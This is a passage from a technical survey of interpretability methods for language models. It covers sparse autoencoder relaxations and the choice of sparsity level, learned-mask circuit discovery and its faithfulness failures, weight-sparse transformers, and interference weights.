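The elastic net usually left fewer latents dead, but its reconstructions were always worse, and much worse on Llama. None of the autoencoders used an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents, so the TopK figures are probably worse than a standard training run would give. The reason fewer latents died is also uncertain. Chaudhry and colleagues credit heavier penalties on the most active latents, but their formula gives those latents the lightest L1 penalties. The squared penalty, which does fall most heavily on large activations, may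 explain more of the improvement. Chaudhry and colleagues did not assess whether people could interpret the latents, so it is unclear whether the additional live ones correspond to real concepts.

### Recovery of known features

*SynthSAEBench* allows autoencoder designs to be compared directly on data whose true features are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated activations in 768 dimensions from 16,384 features, of which 34 are active on average. Some features are correlated, and many belong to hierarchies, so that "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. The autoencoders have only 4,096 latents, because a language model probably has more features than any autoencoder trained on it has latents. The researchers varied L0 from 15 to 45, with five seeds at each level, and used an automatic controller to keep the L1 and JumpReLU autoencoders at the target L0.

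One score for the latents is the average cosine similarity between each latent's direction and its matched true feature. The other is each latent's F1 score as a detector of the feature it resembles most.

JumpReLU and BatchTopK were close on both scores, with almost identical F1 at an L0 of 20 or 25. On GPT-2, however, 62% of JumpReLU's latents were stable, compared with 52% of BatchTopK's. The data in the two comparisons are very different, but the results suggest that a more stable design does not necessarily recover more of the true features.

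The best design on both scores was a Matryoshka autoencoder, which reconstructs the input several times, first using only the first part of its dictionary and then progressively larger parts. This encourages it to put common, general features first. Its F1 peaked at about 0.88, although it explained less variance than most others. The version tested selects latents with BatchTopK, so its advantage over plain BatchTopK comes from the loss, not the activation function. Supervised linear classifiers reached an average F1 of 0.97 on the most frequent features, so the activations did contain the information.

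Matching pursuit, by contrast, explained the most variance but scored poorly on both measures of recovery. It selects latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before selecting the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, which made them overlap more, its reconstructions improved but its recovery got worse. It apparently reduced the reconstruction error by using accidental overlaps between features.

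In one variant of the test, where the strength of each feature varied widely from input to input, the directions learned by L1 autoencoders matched the true features better than those of any other design. The ranking of the relaxations therefore depends on properties of the data that researchers can set in a simulation but do not know for a real language model. The benchmark also represents every feature as a single direction, so it excludes the circular or otherwise curved concepts that some researchers have found.

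### When the sparsity level is wrong

Some errors that seem to come from the activation function come from having the wrong number of active latents (L0). *Sparse but Wrong* shows that an autoencoder with the wrong L0 mixes correlated features together, even when the data contain only clean, orthogonal features.

For example, suppose features A and B are perpendicular and have length 1. In ten inputs, A appears alone once, B appears alone once, both appear together twice, and the other six inputs contain neither. If an autoencoder can use only one latent per input, the true dictionary {A, B} misses a feature whenever both are present, for a total squared error of 2. Replacing B with the mixture (A + B)/√2 reduces the error to 0.5, because only the input with B alone is now wrong. Training to minimize the error will therefore push the dictionary toward the mixture. If the autoencoder can use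 two latents per input, the true dictionary has no error, while the mixed one still has an error of at least 0.5.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observed this in BatchTopK autoencoders. Their smallest model had five features, two of them active on average, with one feature positively correlated with the other four. The autoencoder learned all five features at an L0 of 2 but failed to at 1.8, even though training then started from the correct dictionary. The latents for the other four features each mixed in some of the correlated feature, with a negative sign when the correlations were negative.

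On the 50-feature data mentioned earlier, where the true L0 is 11, every latent mixed features at an L0 of 5. Some mixing also occurred at an L0 of 18, but many latents remained correct. At an L0 of 5, the mixed dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true features, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88, so comparing reconstruction at equal sparsity would have led to rejecting the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary is not a local minimum, so training moves away from it whatever the random seed.

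JumpReLU autoencoders followed broadly the same pattern, so the mixing does not depend on one particular relaxation. The relaxation does affect how easily training reaches the right L0, since JumpReLU autoencoders trained with Anthropic's recipe tend to settle near it. Comparing designs at a single L0 may favor whichever design that L0 suits.

For a real model, nobody knows the right L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest looking at the average absolute cosine between pairs of dictionary directions, since latents that mix the same features resemble one another. On artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Small groups of latents also best predicted properties of the text at roughly that L0. The measure is more useful for detecting an L0 that is too low than for finding the exact value, because its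 curve can be nearly flat over a wide range. Many publicly available autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

Choosing k by agreement between seeds could lead to a value that is too low. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, lowering k from 80 to 32 raised the stable share of TopK latents from 50% to 62%. The right L0 may be different for GPT-2, but continuing to lower k to make latents more reproducible could produce latents that mix features and still reappear reliably across seeds.

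The order of sparsity levels during training also matters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders on the 50-feature data, changing the L0 steadily to the correct value of 11 and then holding it there. Autoencoders that started at an L0 of 20 learned the correct features, but those that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end. Mixtures learned at a low L0 seem to form a local minimum that training cannot easily leave, and going from dense to sparse seems to avoid it.

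### Soft selection and annealing

Two methods from 2026 make the top-k choice soft and then harden it. In *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) use a small additional network to predict how many latents each input needs. During training, a soft top-k operator gives every latent a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to the predicted number. A falling temperature pushes these weights towards 0 or 1, but they never quite get there, and Stępień and colleagues found that the autoencoder could store information in latents with tiny nonzero weights. They therefore freeze the small network late in training and switch to a hard top-k, so that the autoencoder adapts to the selection it will use afterwards.

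A test on activations from Gemma 2 2B measured absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one. For example, a latent for words starting with L might fail to fire on "lion" because a separate "lion" latent fires instead. Lower absorption scores are better. With a target of 80 active latents, SoftSAE scored 0.09, BatchTopK 0.12, TopK 0.16 and a Matryoshka autoencoder 0.02. With a target of 20, SoftSAE scored 0.30, slightly worse than TopK at 0.26. SoftSAE changes both the softness of the selection and the number of latents per input, so either could be responsible for these differences.

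When Stępień and colleagues tested annealing separately, they measured only reconstruction, on activations from the image model CLIP. Annealing the temperature and the target number of latents improved reconstruction slightly but consistently. They did not report whether it also changed the latents.

LaPrune, which keeps the mask's total fixed while hardening it, gives a clearer result on a simpler problem. Antczak and colleagues trained a classifier on 200 input variables, ten of which carried information, and had it select ten. Starting with equal weights and gradually hardening them recovered the right variables with an average F1 of 0.86 over 20 seeds. Keeping the selection nearly hard throughout gave 0.80, and a hard top-k with a straight-through estimator gave 0.38. Annealing therefore improved the selection of variables, but the annealed classifier was slightly less accurate than the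 one kept nearly hard throughout (87.2% against 88.2%).

The advantage of annealing did not carry over to autoencoders. Antczak and colleagues trained them on activations from an image classifier, with 4,096 latents and 32 active after training. The annealed version left 35.9% of the variance unexplained, compared with 34.6% for fixed hardness, and its latents were slightly less useful for predicting the image's class. Both did far better than hard top-k, which had a larger error than predicting the average activation. However, the hard top-k version had no auxiliary loss to revive dead latents, so it is probably much weaker than a standard TopK autoencoder. The comparison did not examine the latents themselves, so it does not show whether annealing led the autoencoder to learn different features.

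## Circuit discovery: learned masks over a trained transformer

A circuit is the small part of a network said to carry out one behavior. To find one, researchers freeze a trained model's weights and train a mask that determines which parts stay active on a chosen task, with a penalty on the number of parts kept. The relaxations are the same as in pruning, which only requires the smaller network to perform well. A circuit must also match what the original network computes, a property called faithfulness that the usual training loss does not measure directly.

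### What a mask removes and what replaces it

A transformer processes text in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between words, and an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so component i receives

y₀ + y₁ + … + yᵢ₋₁,

where y₀ represents the input text and the other terms are the outputs of earlier components. In the most common description, the components are nodes and each term in this sum is an edge. Removing a node removes its output everywhere, while removing an edge removes it from the input of just one later component. GPT-2 small, the usual test model, has about 32,500 edges. Some researchers mask smaller parts, such as single neurons or weights.

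Something has to take the place of a removed part. Suppose a component outputs 6 when a prompt mentions a woman and 4 when it mentions a man. On a prompt about a woman,

- zero ablation replaces the 6 with 0;
- mean ablation replaces it with 5, the average over a set of prompts;
- interchange ablation replaces it with 4, the output on a matching prompt about a man.

Zero ablation also removes the constant part of the output, which later components may rely on, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is not necessarily a neutral value for the model. Interchange ablation preserves whatever the two prompts have in common, so the circuit only needs to include the components that handle their differences. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a circuit-discovery toolkit, the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

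### Subnetwork probing

In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) studied what grammatical information BERT, an early language model, had learned. They searched for a subnetwork of BERT that performs a task requiring this information, because the usual probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, may learn the task by itself. They set removed weights to zero and trained only the mask and a simple output layer. The mask consists of hard concrete gates, and the loss is the task loss plus the usual penalty on the expected share of open gates. The penalty strength is zero for the first quarter of training, rises steadily over the next half and then stays constant. At the end, a threshold turns each gate into 0 or 1, as *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes for the same method.

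Masks can make even random weights perform a task, so Cao and colleagues repeated the procedure on copies of BERT with random weights. The table shows the scores when each mask entry controlled a whole neuron.

| Task | Trained BERT | Random layers, trained word embeddings | All weights random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Finding which words depend on which | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
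| Finding names of people, places and organizations | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

The 33-point gap on word dependencies is good evidence that the trained layers contain something a mask cannot create from random layers. The evidence is much weaker for parts of speech, which depend largely on the word itself. The subnetworks in trained BERT were also concentrated in particular layers, while those in random layers were spread evenly. But the method's subnetworks are too large for a person to follow step by step.

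### Edge Pruning

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, mask the edges between components instead. An edge from component j with gate z contributes

z · yⱼ + (1 − z) · ỹⱼ,

where ỹⱼ is the component's output on a corrupted prompt, so a half-open gate blends the two. The standard test task is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model must complete a sentence such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to" with "Anna". The corrupted prompt uses different names.

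The loss has two parts. One is the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's, which is zero when their next-word probabilities match. The other pushes the mask toward a target sparsity that rises gradually during training. Bhaskar and colleagues found it hard to reach high sparsity with edge gates alone, so they gave each component a second gate that can shut all its outgoing edges at once.

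They then choose a rounding threshold that preserves the average gate value. If four gates end at 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, so the threshold must round two of them to 1 and two to 0. On IOI with 200 examples and 96.6% of edges removed, the circuit's KL divergence from the full model was 0.25. With ACDC, a search method that tests edges one at a time, the divergence was 0.92 and the search took almost seven times as long.

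Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether Edge Pruning could recover known circuits, using two small transformers compiled from programs. One calculates what fraction of the symbols so far are x's, and the other reverses a list. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits perfectly, using zero ablation. The result is encouraging, but the networks had only two and three layers, and pruning the list-reversing one took extra tuning because training easily removed too many or too few edges.

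The largest test used CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters and 3.87 million edges. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and True". Bhaskar and colleagues trained one circuit on prompts with an instruction and another on prompts with three worked examples. Each run took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs.

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
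|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| Trained on instruction prompts | 1,041 | 79.3% | 74.5% |
| Trained on example prompts | 1,464 | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.5% | 68.3% |

They infer from the overlap that the model uses much the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. The shared edges make up 35% of the edges that appear in at least one of the two circuits. By the same measure, GPT-2 circuits for the same task that differed only in their random seed typically shared 50–70%. Without repeated runs on CodeLlama, it is hard to tell how much of the difference between its two circuits comes from the prompts. The rest of the model is not necessarily idle, even though the circuits have few edges, because the removed edges still supply activations from the corrupted prompt.

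Bhaskar and colleagues also checked four GPT-2 circuits by removing one circuit edge at a time, both from the circuit and from the full model. Every edge that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit, but some edges mattered only to the circuit. They warn that a circuit can reproduce the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them.

### DiscoGP and the case for zero ablation

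Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, argue that a circuit should work without any help from the parts outside it. Their method, DiscoGP, masks both weights and edges and replaces removed parts with zero. Each gate draws a random value between 0 and 1 and rounds it, with a straight-through estimator supplying the gradient. The loss combines three terms:

- a faithfulness term, which is low when the circuit gives the full model's answer a high probability;
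- a completeness term, which is low when the model without the circuit guesses evenly among the possible answers;
- a sparsity term, which penalizes open gates.

On IOI, DiscoGP found a circuit with 1.8% of the weights and 2.0% of the edges that chose the right name every time. The rest of the model was right 49% of the time, about chance. An ACDC circuit scored 51.6% in the same test, but ACDC had selected its edges with a different ablation. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC with zero ablation from the start. The resulting circuits averaged 87.5%, although they kept almost three times the share of edges.

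Yu and colleagues also object that interchange ablation changes activations very little. On IOI, an edge's activations on the original and corrupted prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, compared with 0.597 for an unrelated sentence. However, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 even though the second entry, which might identify the name, has the opposite sign. The measurement shows that a circuit found this way receives a lot of input from outside the circuit, but not that this input reveals the answer.

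A circuit can also pass the completeness test by including a few bottlenecks, even if it omits other parts the model uses. In GPT-2, for example, Chen and colleagues identified three edges such that removing any two of them, with the rest of the model intact, reduced IOI accuracy from 100% to about 31%.

### Pruning nodes with a hard mask

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) wanted circuits small enough for a person to understand completely. They trained transformers on Python code, holding most weights at zero, then looked for circuits made of very small nodes. A node can be a single neuron, one number in an attention head's calculations, or a place where a layer reads or writes one entry of the residual stream. Each of their 20 tasks is a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation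 mark.

Every node has a trainable number between −1 and 1. In the forward pass, a hard threshold keeps the node if this number is positive and otherwise replaces the node's activation with its average over the training text. The backward pass uses the slope of a sigmoid as a surrogate gradient. The loss is the task loss plus a constant times the number of nodes kept. Gao and colleagues began their tuning at a temperature of 1, where the sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at zero and 0.20 at −1 and 1. The surrogate is therefore almost a scaled-down straight-through estimator, and nodes that training has removed can return.

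The method needed a lot of tuning: an automatic search tried 256 settings for each combination of model and task, and the early ones generally gave poor circuits. Gao and colleagues then searched for the number of nodes that exactly reached a target loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. This sometimes differed substantially from the number kept in training. The two can differ because training balances size against loss, while the last step fixes the loss and adjusts the size. Rounding half-open gates is not the cause, since the mask was hard throughout.

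Gao and colleagues also rescaled and shifted the pruned model's output scores, which were often badly calibrated, though they acknowledge that this step may not be principled. Training the masks gave much smaller circuits than keeping the nodes with the highest gradient-based scores, and hard concrete gates did no better than the surrogate. They removed some leftover nodes by hand from the circuits they studied in detail.

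To check faithfulness, they ablated only the circuit's nodes, which severely damaged performance on the task. They acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test, but argue that unusual activations should hurt a circuit's performance much more often than help it.

### Small circuits that misrepresent the model

In February 2026, a researcher who had reimplemented this method published evidence that it can produce unfaithful circuits. The replication used small transformers trained on simple stories, and it mostly confirmed that models with sparse weights have smaller circuits than dense ones at the same loss. The circuits also looked interpretable, but closer tests raised doubts about their faithfulness.

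In one task, the model reads a phrase containing a name and predicts "he" or "she". The researcher made the task nonsensical by changing the right answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names. The original model has no reason to contain a circuit for this altered task, but pruning still found one with over 95% accuracy and only about 30 nodes. The real task needed about 10 nodes at a similar loss.

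A mask can create new behavior by removing a node that normally cancels out another. Suppose that, for male names, one node adds 4 to the score for "is" and another subtracts 4. In the full model, the score does not depend on the name. Removing the second node makes it depend on the name's gender, although the first node works as before.

Nodes also changed roles after pruning. One node responded positively to male names in the original model but negatively to female names in the circuit. Another classified sentences as questions only after pruning. In a pronoun circuit, an attention head attended equally to every word because pruning had removed the nodes that direct its attention. The circuit still worked because its remaining nodes responded almost only to names. In the original model, the head attended strongly to the name, so the circuit left out an important part of the computation.

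The most direct test used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". The two names in each training prompt had different genders, so a model could find the right pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model was right on 89% of these prompts and on 81% of prompts where both names had the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first rule. The researcher pruned it 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts, as they would if they used the second rule.

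Part of the problem may be that transformers rescale their activations before producing an output. Pruning makes the activations smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what remains, and a few nodes with weak effects can then determine the answer. When the researcher kept the original model's scaling, the circuits became much larger. They did better on same-gender prompts in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one.

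The researcher limits the conclusion to the pruning algorithm and says that the results are little evidence about whether training sparse models is a good approach. The experiments also used zero ablation, an important departure from Gao and colleagues' method. The researcher switched to it because it usually gave much smaller circuits, but later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful, though it would have made the pronoun task's circuit larger by around 100 nodes. The experiments therefore do not show how often the original method fails in the same ways.

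### Relaxation, ablation or objective

The relaxation is probably not the main cause of these failures. The mask was hard throughout training, and 77 runs reached the target loss, so a discretization gap cannot explain why many of their circuits were wrong. Even an exhaustive search over masks would allow a circuit based on either pronoun rule and select the smaller one.

The relaxation could still affect which of the acceptable circuits a training run finds. The mask's numbers persist between training steps, as quantized weights do, so Schoenbauer and colleagues' equivalence argument suggests that the exact shape of the surrogate gradient matters little. That argument does not apply to switching from surrogate gradients to hard concrete gates. Gao and colleagues tried both for pruning but did not report whether the two methods kept the same nodes.

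The choice of ablation clearly affects circuit size, but no single choice is always the strictest. In Chen and colleagues' ACDC runs on IOI, circuits averaged 2,195 edges with zero ablation and 353 with interchange ablation. In the February replication, zero ablation usually gave smaller circuits than mean ablation. One possible reason for the difference is that ACDC tests edges one at a time, while a trained mask can find combinations of removals that offset each other. This also weakens Gao and colleagues' defense of mean ablation, because even if unusual activations hurt performance in most cases, training selects for the exceptions.

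The training objective also has a large effect on how much circuits from different seeds overlap. When Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on IOI with different seeds, the least similar pair of circuits shared 34% of their edges with the original KL loss, but only 6.4% with a loss based only on the right answer. Yu and colleagues reject the KL loss because it penalizes a circuit for differences unrelated to the task. But reproducing more of the model's output is also a stricter requirement, so fewer circuits satisfy it. The higher agreement does not prove that the KL circuits are correct.

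DiscoGP circuits varied even more. In 20 runs on IOI with different seeds, the circuits averaged 987 edges and almost perfect accuracy, but only 20 edges appeared in all of them. Chen and colleagues then added a penalty for reusing edges and found two circuits that both solved the task perfectly and shared only 96 edges, about twice as many as random selections of those sizes would share. They conclude that the model contains many mechanisms for the same task, all active in normal use. The nonsense task suggests that some of these circuits may instead work only because the mask has removed everything else.

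Overlap figures also depend on how researchers calculate them. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, extracted circuits from dense and sparse versions of a transformer trained to predict steps in proofs. The circuits seemed to share many attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between equally scored heads, but far fewer when ties were broken at random. Some disagreement is numerical noise. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), which trains masks over 74,160 nodes of an image model, reports that two identical runs differed on about 3% of the nodes.

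### Removing parts in random or adversarial combinations

Adding same-gender prompts to the training data would rule out the wrong pronoun rule, but only because the researcher knew to look for it. A more general remedy is to change how the mask treats the parts outside the circuit. The usual test removes them all at once. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, argue that if parts are truly unnecessary for an input, removing any combination of them, fully or partly, should not change the output. In the earlier example, a circuit that keeps the node that adds 4 and drops the one that subtracts 4 passes the usual test on the nonsense task, but restoring the second node makes it fail.

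With n parts outside the circuit, there are 2ⁿ combinations to check. Random sampling covers typical combinations but can miss a rare one that breaks the circuit. An adversary, an optimizer that searches for the most damaging combination, is more likely to find it. Bushnaq and colleagues use adversarial ablation to train their decomposition of a model's weights. But an adversary that can choose a different combination for every prompt can also break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. Requiring a single combination for a whole batch of prompts helps prevent this.

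Another approach is to search for the inputs where a circuit's output differs most from the full model's, as *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) did for three published circuits. Such a search could expose the wrong pronoun rule if its pool of prompts included names of the same gender.

Stricter tests will probably make circuits larger. Gao and colleagues replaced the activations of supposedly irrelevant nodes with values drawn from other training text, and found that circuits had much more difficulty passing this test than mean ablation. The February experiments did not train masks with random or adversarial removal, so they do not show whether sparse models would still have smaller circuits than dense models under such a test.

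## Transformers trained with mostly zero weights

Circuit discovery usually means searching for a small mechanism inside a model that wasn't trained to have one. Gao and colleagues instead pruned circuits from models they had trained to be sparse. Because nearly all the weights in these models are zero, each neuron has only a few connections, and a circuit is more likely to be small enough to understand.

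The training method uses no sparsity penalty, temperature or surrogate gradient for the weights. Once sparsification begins, the network has exact zeros in every forward pass, and the number of nonzero weights it can keep changes gradually.

### Keeping the largest weights after every step

Gao and colleagues train models that resemble GPT-2. After each update with AdamW, a variant of Adam, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping the same fraction in every matrix. They do the same for biases and word embeddings. The sparsest models keep about 1 weight in 1,000. They also make the activations mildly sparse, usually by keeping only the largest quarter at each point in the network.

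The number of weights kept falls linearly over the first half of training, or over the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. The learning rate follows its usual schedule, multiplied by a factor proportional to 1/√L0, where L0 is the number of nonzero weights. For a target of keeping 1 in 1,000 weights and the standard schedule, this works out as follows.

| Training completed | Weights kept | Learning-rate factor, relative to the start |
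|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 |
| 25% | 50% | 1.4 |
| 45% | 10% | 3.1 |
| 49.5% | 1.1% | 9.5 |
| 50% onward | 0.1% | 32 |

The last hundredfold cut, from 10% of the weights to 0.1%, takes only 5% of training. Zhu and Gupta's cubic schedule for gradual pruning removes weights more slowly at the end. With the same target and pruning period, it would already have only 0.2% of the weights left when training is 45% complete.

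A weight that has been set to zero can become nonzero again, because backpropagation computes a gradient for every weight, including those at zero. If a weight connects a unit with activation a to a unit whose input has loss derivative δ, its gradient is aδ. This does not depend on the weight's own value, so a weight of zero usually still has a nonzero gradient. If the weight were multiplied by a mask, a mask entry of zero would make the weight's gradient zero. AdamW also keeps running averages of past gradients for every weight, including those at zero.

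Suppose a matrix can keep two of its four weights, which are currently 0.5, 0.02, 0 and 0. If an update adds 0.025 to the third weight and nothing to the first two, the third becomes larger than the second and takes its place. If the learning rate is half as large, the third weight reaches only 0.0125, and the computer resets it to zero. This repeats at every step for as long as the gradient stays the same, so the weight never returns. In quantized training, a hidden weight would have accumulated the first two updates and crossed the threshold.

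A removed weight therefore has to overtake the smallest surviving weight in a single step. This may be one reason sparser models need higher learning rates, though Gao and colleagues report this need only as an empirical finding.

Dense gradients also take a lot of computation, because every update must be calculated to determine which small share ends up in the model. Gao and colleagues tried keeping AdamW's running averages only for the most important weights, but training suffered noticeably. Graphics chips also handle scattered zeros inefficiently, since they are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. Overall, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for training and use as dense models of similar capability.

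### Smaller circuits and weaker models

Gao and colleagues measured interpretability by circuit size. After pruning the model for each of their 20 coding tasks, they counted the nonzero weights connecting the remaining nodes. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted its training text about equally well.

That figure depends on mask-based pruning, which can produce circuits that misrepresent the model. Drori's February 2026 replication, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, raised this problem. It also found that on one of its three tasks, predicting whether a sentence ends with a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the reduction was smaller than on the other two tasks.

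When the total number of parameters is fixed, keeping fewer nonzero weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Gao and colleagues found that widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller and predictions better. Doubling the width doubles the number of neurons in a layer and quadruples the number of entries in its weight matrices. With the same number of nonzero weights, each neuron has half as many connections on average, but those connections can be in more places. Training on more text also improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

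So far, the gains have not extended to large models. Gao and colleagues had difficulty preserving interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and the November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this as a challenge.

Even a fully understood sparse model does not directly explain a dense one, so Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. They changed one channel in the sparse model that tracks whether a string opened with a single or double quotation mark. Translating this change into the dense model sharply raised its probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A test on a second task had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

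### How one model closes a string

The clearest example of a readable circuit closes a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

It works in two steps. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either type, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In the second step, an attention head averages the values at all positions so far, giving more weight to positions whose keys match the current position's query. The first neuron supplies the key and the second supplies the value, so the head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

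Suppose the query is 1, and the key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at 19 other positions. The head gives the opening mark a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 19) = 0.89. If the value there is +1 for a double mark or −1 for a single one, and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs +0.89 or −0.89. The sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

The query appears to be constant. When Gao and colleagues fixed it at one value across all the training text, the loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero. The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, nine of which belong to this circuit, so someone could plausibly trace the circuit without starting from a chosen task. However, only some of its nodes kept a single clear meaning across the full training text.

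A second circuit led to a prediction about new inputs. When the model closes a list, it must write either one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and writes two if the average is high enough. In a nested list, two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to close long nested lists as if they were flat. The complete, unpruned model made this mistake, as did similarly capable dense models. This is better evidence of the circuit's faithfulness than a low loss on the original task, because the prediction concerned the full model's behavior on inputs outside that task.

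These circuits are favorable examples. Gao and colleagues chose three tasks for their apparent simplicity and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each. The bracket circuit's main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and they doubt that anyone could easily trace the circuit without knowing the task.

### Annealing and hard concrete gates

Gao and colleagues tested several parts of the training method separately. Annealing from dense to sparse over a large part of training gave a substantially lower loss than imposing the final sparsity from the start. But annealing helped only when the learning rate rose as the number of nonzero weights fell, instead of following an ordinary schedule.

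A long anneal may not be necessary. Gao and colleagues mention other schedules that dropped to the target sparsity within the first few training steps and reached a similar final loss. A bug in their code also suggests this. It made the embeddings and biases go from dense to sparse in relatively few steps midway through training, while the other weights followed the gradual schedule. Fixing the bug seemed to make both the predictions and the interpretability very slightly worse, so they left it in.

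Gao and colleagues also compared top-k with random hard concrete gates on a small language-modeling task. With a strong penalty, the gated model often shut off all its weights and stopped learning. To prevent this, they set a minimum for the penalty, so that removing weights beyond a certain point no longer reduced it, and started training with some weights already at zero. Even with these changes, the gates gave a slightly higher loss than top-k at every sparsity level. This agrees with Gale and colleagues' results for translation at high sparsity.

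Almost all of these tests compare only loss. The remark about the bug mentions interpretability but does not identify any circuits that changed. None of the tests shows whether annealing changes the circuits a model learns, or whether models trained with top-k learn the same circuits as models trained with hard concrete gates.

Sheng and Fu come closer to such a comparison. They trained their proof-step transformers at five sparsity levels, from dense to 90% zeros, with three seeds each, and compared circuits from a dense model and one with 75% zeros. The groups of connections overlapped little, sometimes close to what random selection would give. But they used the same top-k method for all the sparse models, so the result is about the amount of sparsity rather than the choice of relaxation.

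### Two-valued activations

A circuit with few connections can still be hard to explain if the strength of each activation matters, because a full explanation would have to cover every level an activation can take, not just whether it is on or off. Gao and colleagues therefore tested whether each node in a pruned circuit could work with only two values.

They replaced each activation x with a step function that outputs ℓ when x is below the midpoint between ℓ and r, and r otherwise. To train through this step, they gradually changed the function from the identity to a sigmoid and then to a hard step. The temperature is (1 − p)⁵, where p is the share of training completed, so it falls from 1 to 0.24 after a quarter of training and to 0.03 by the halfway point. They initialized ℓ and r to the averages of each node's activations below and above a trial cut-off.

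Many circuits still worked with two-valued activations. All the circuits had the same loss before the change, so the loss afterwards indicates how well each one tolerated it. The results were noisy, but two trends emerged:

- making the model larger with the same number of nonzero weights made two-valued activations work better;
- keeping more nonzero weights in a model of the same size also made them work better.

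The second trend is the opposite of the one for circuit size, another measure of crispness. The models with the fewest nonzero weights had the smallest circuits, but their activations were harder to reduce to on/off values.

One possible explanation is that a model with few connections has to send more information through each one. In the bracket circuit, a single channel takes three levels, for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list. Two on/off channels could carry the same information but would need more connections. The three-level channel is still easy to understand, so a node can be interpretable even if it doesn't work with only two values.

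### Interference weights

A dense model might also contain a sparse one that could be recovered after training by deleting the connections that aren't useful. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, tested this on a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote the transformer as a network of direct connections between interpretable parts, including input tokens, output tokens and features from a learned dictionary.

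Some of these connections are side effects of compression. The direct path from the 4,096 possible input tokens to the 4,096 output tokens has about 16.8 million connections. But this path runs through only 256 dimensions, so about 2.1 million trained numbers determine all the connections, and training cannot set each one independently. Turner and colleagues call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior.

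For example, the model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", but the strongest direct connection from the last token, "IN", favors "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the model usually outweigh this connection, and whenever it affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Someone who read the largest weights as the model's rules would therefore be misled.

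Turner and colleagues ranked the connections by their estimated effect on the model's predictions. Deleting the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and deleting 85% raised it by 0.07. But rewriting the model had expanded it to about 331 million connections, so the remaining 15% was still about 50 million, roughly 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample, nearly half of the connections reduced the loss on average. Turner and colleagues suspect that a sparser description would require different interpretable parts, because a better ranking of these connections is unlikely to be enough.

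Weight-sparse training avoids this cleanup by limiting the connections from the start. The online note *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes it as a straightforward way to ensure sparse interactions without interference weights, at a "terrible cost" in training. This reasoning assumes that the model's neurons and channels are its features. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this is only partly true, since their models still spread some concepts over several nodes that also do other things.

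### Explaining single weights

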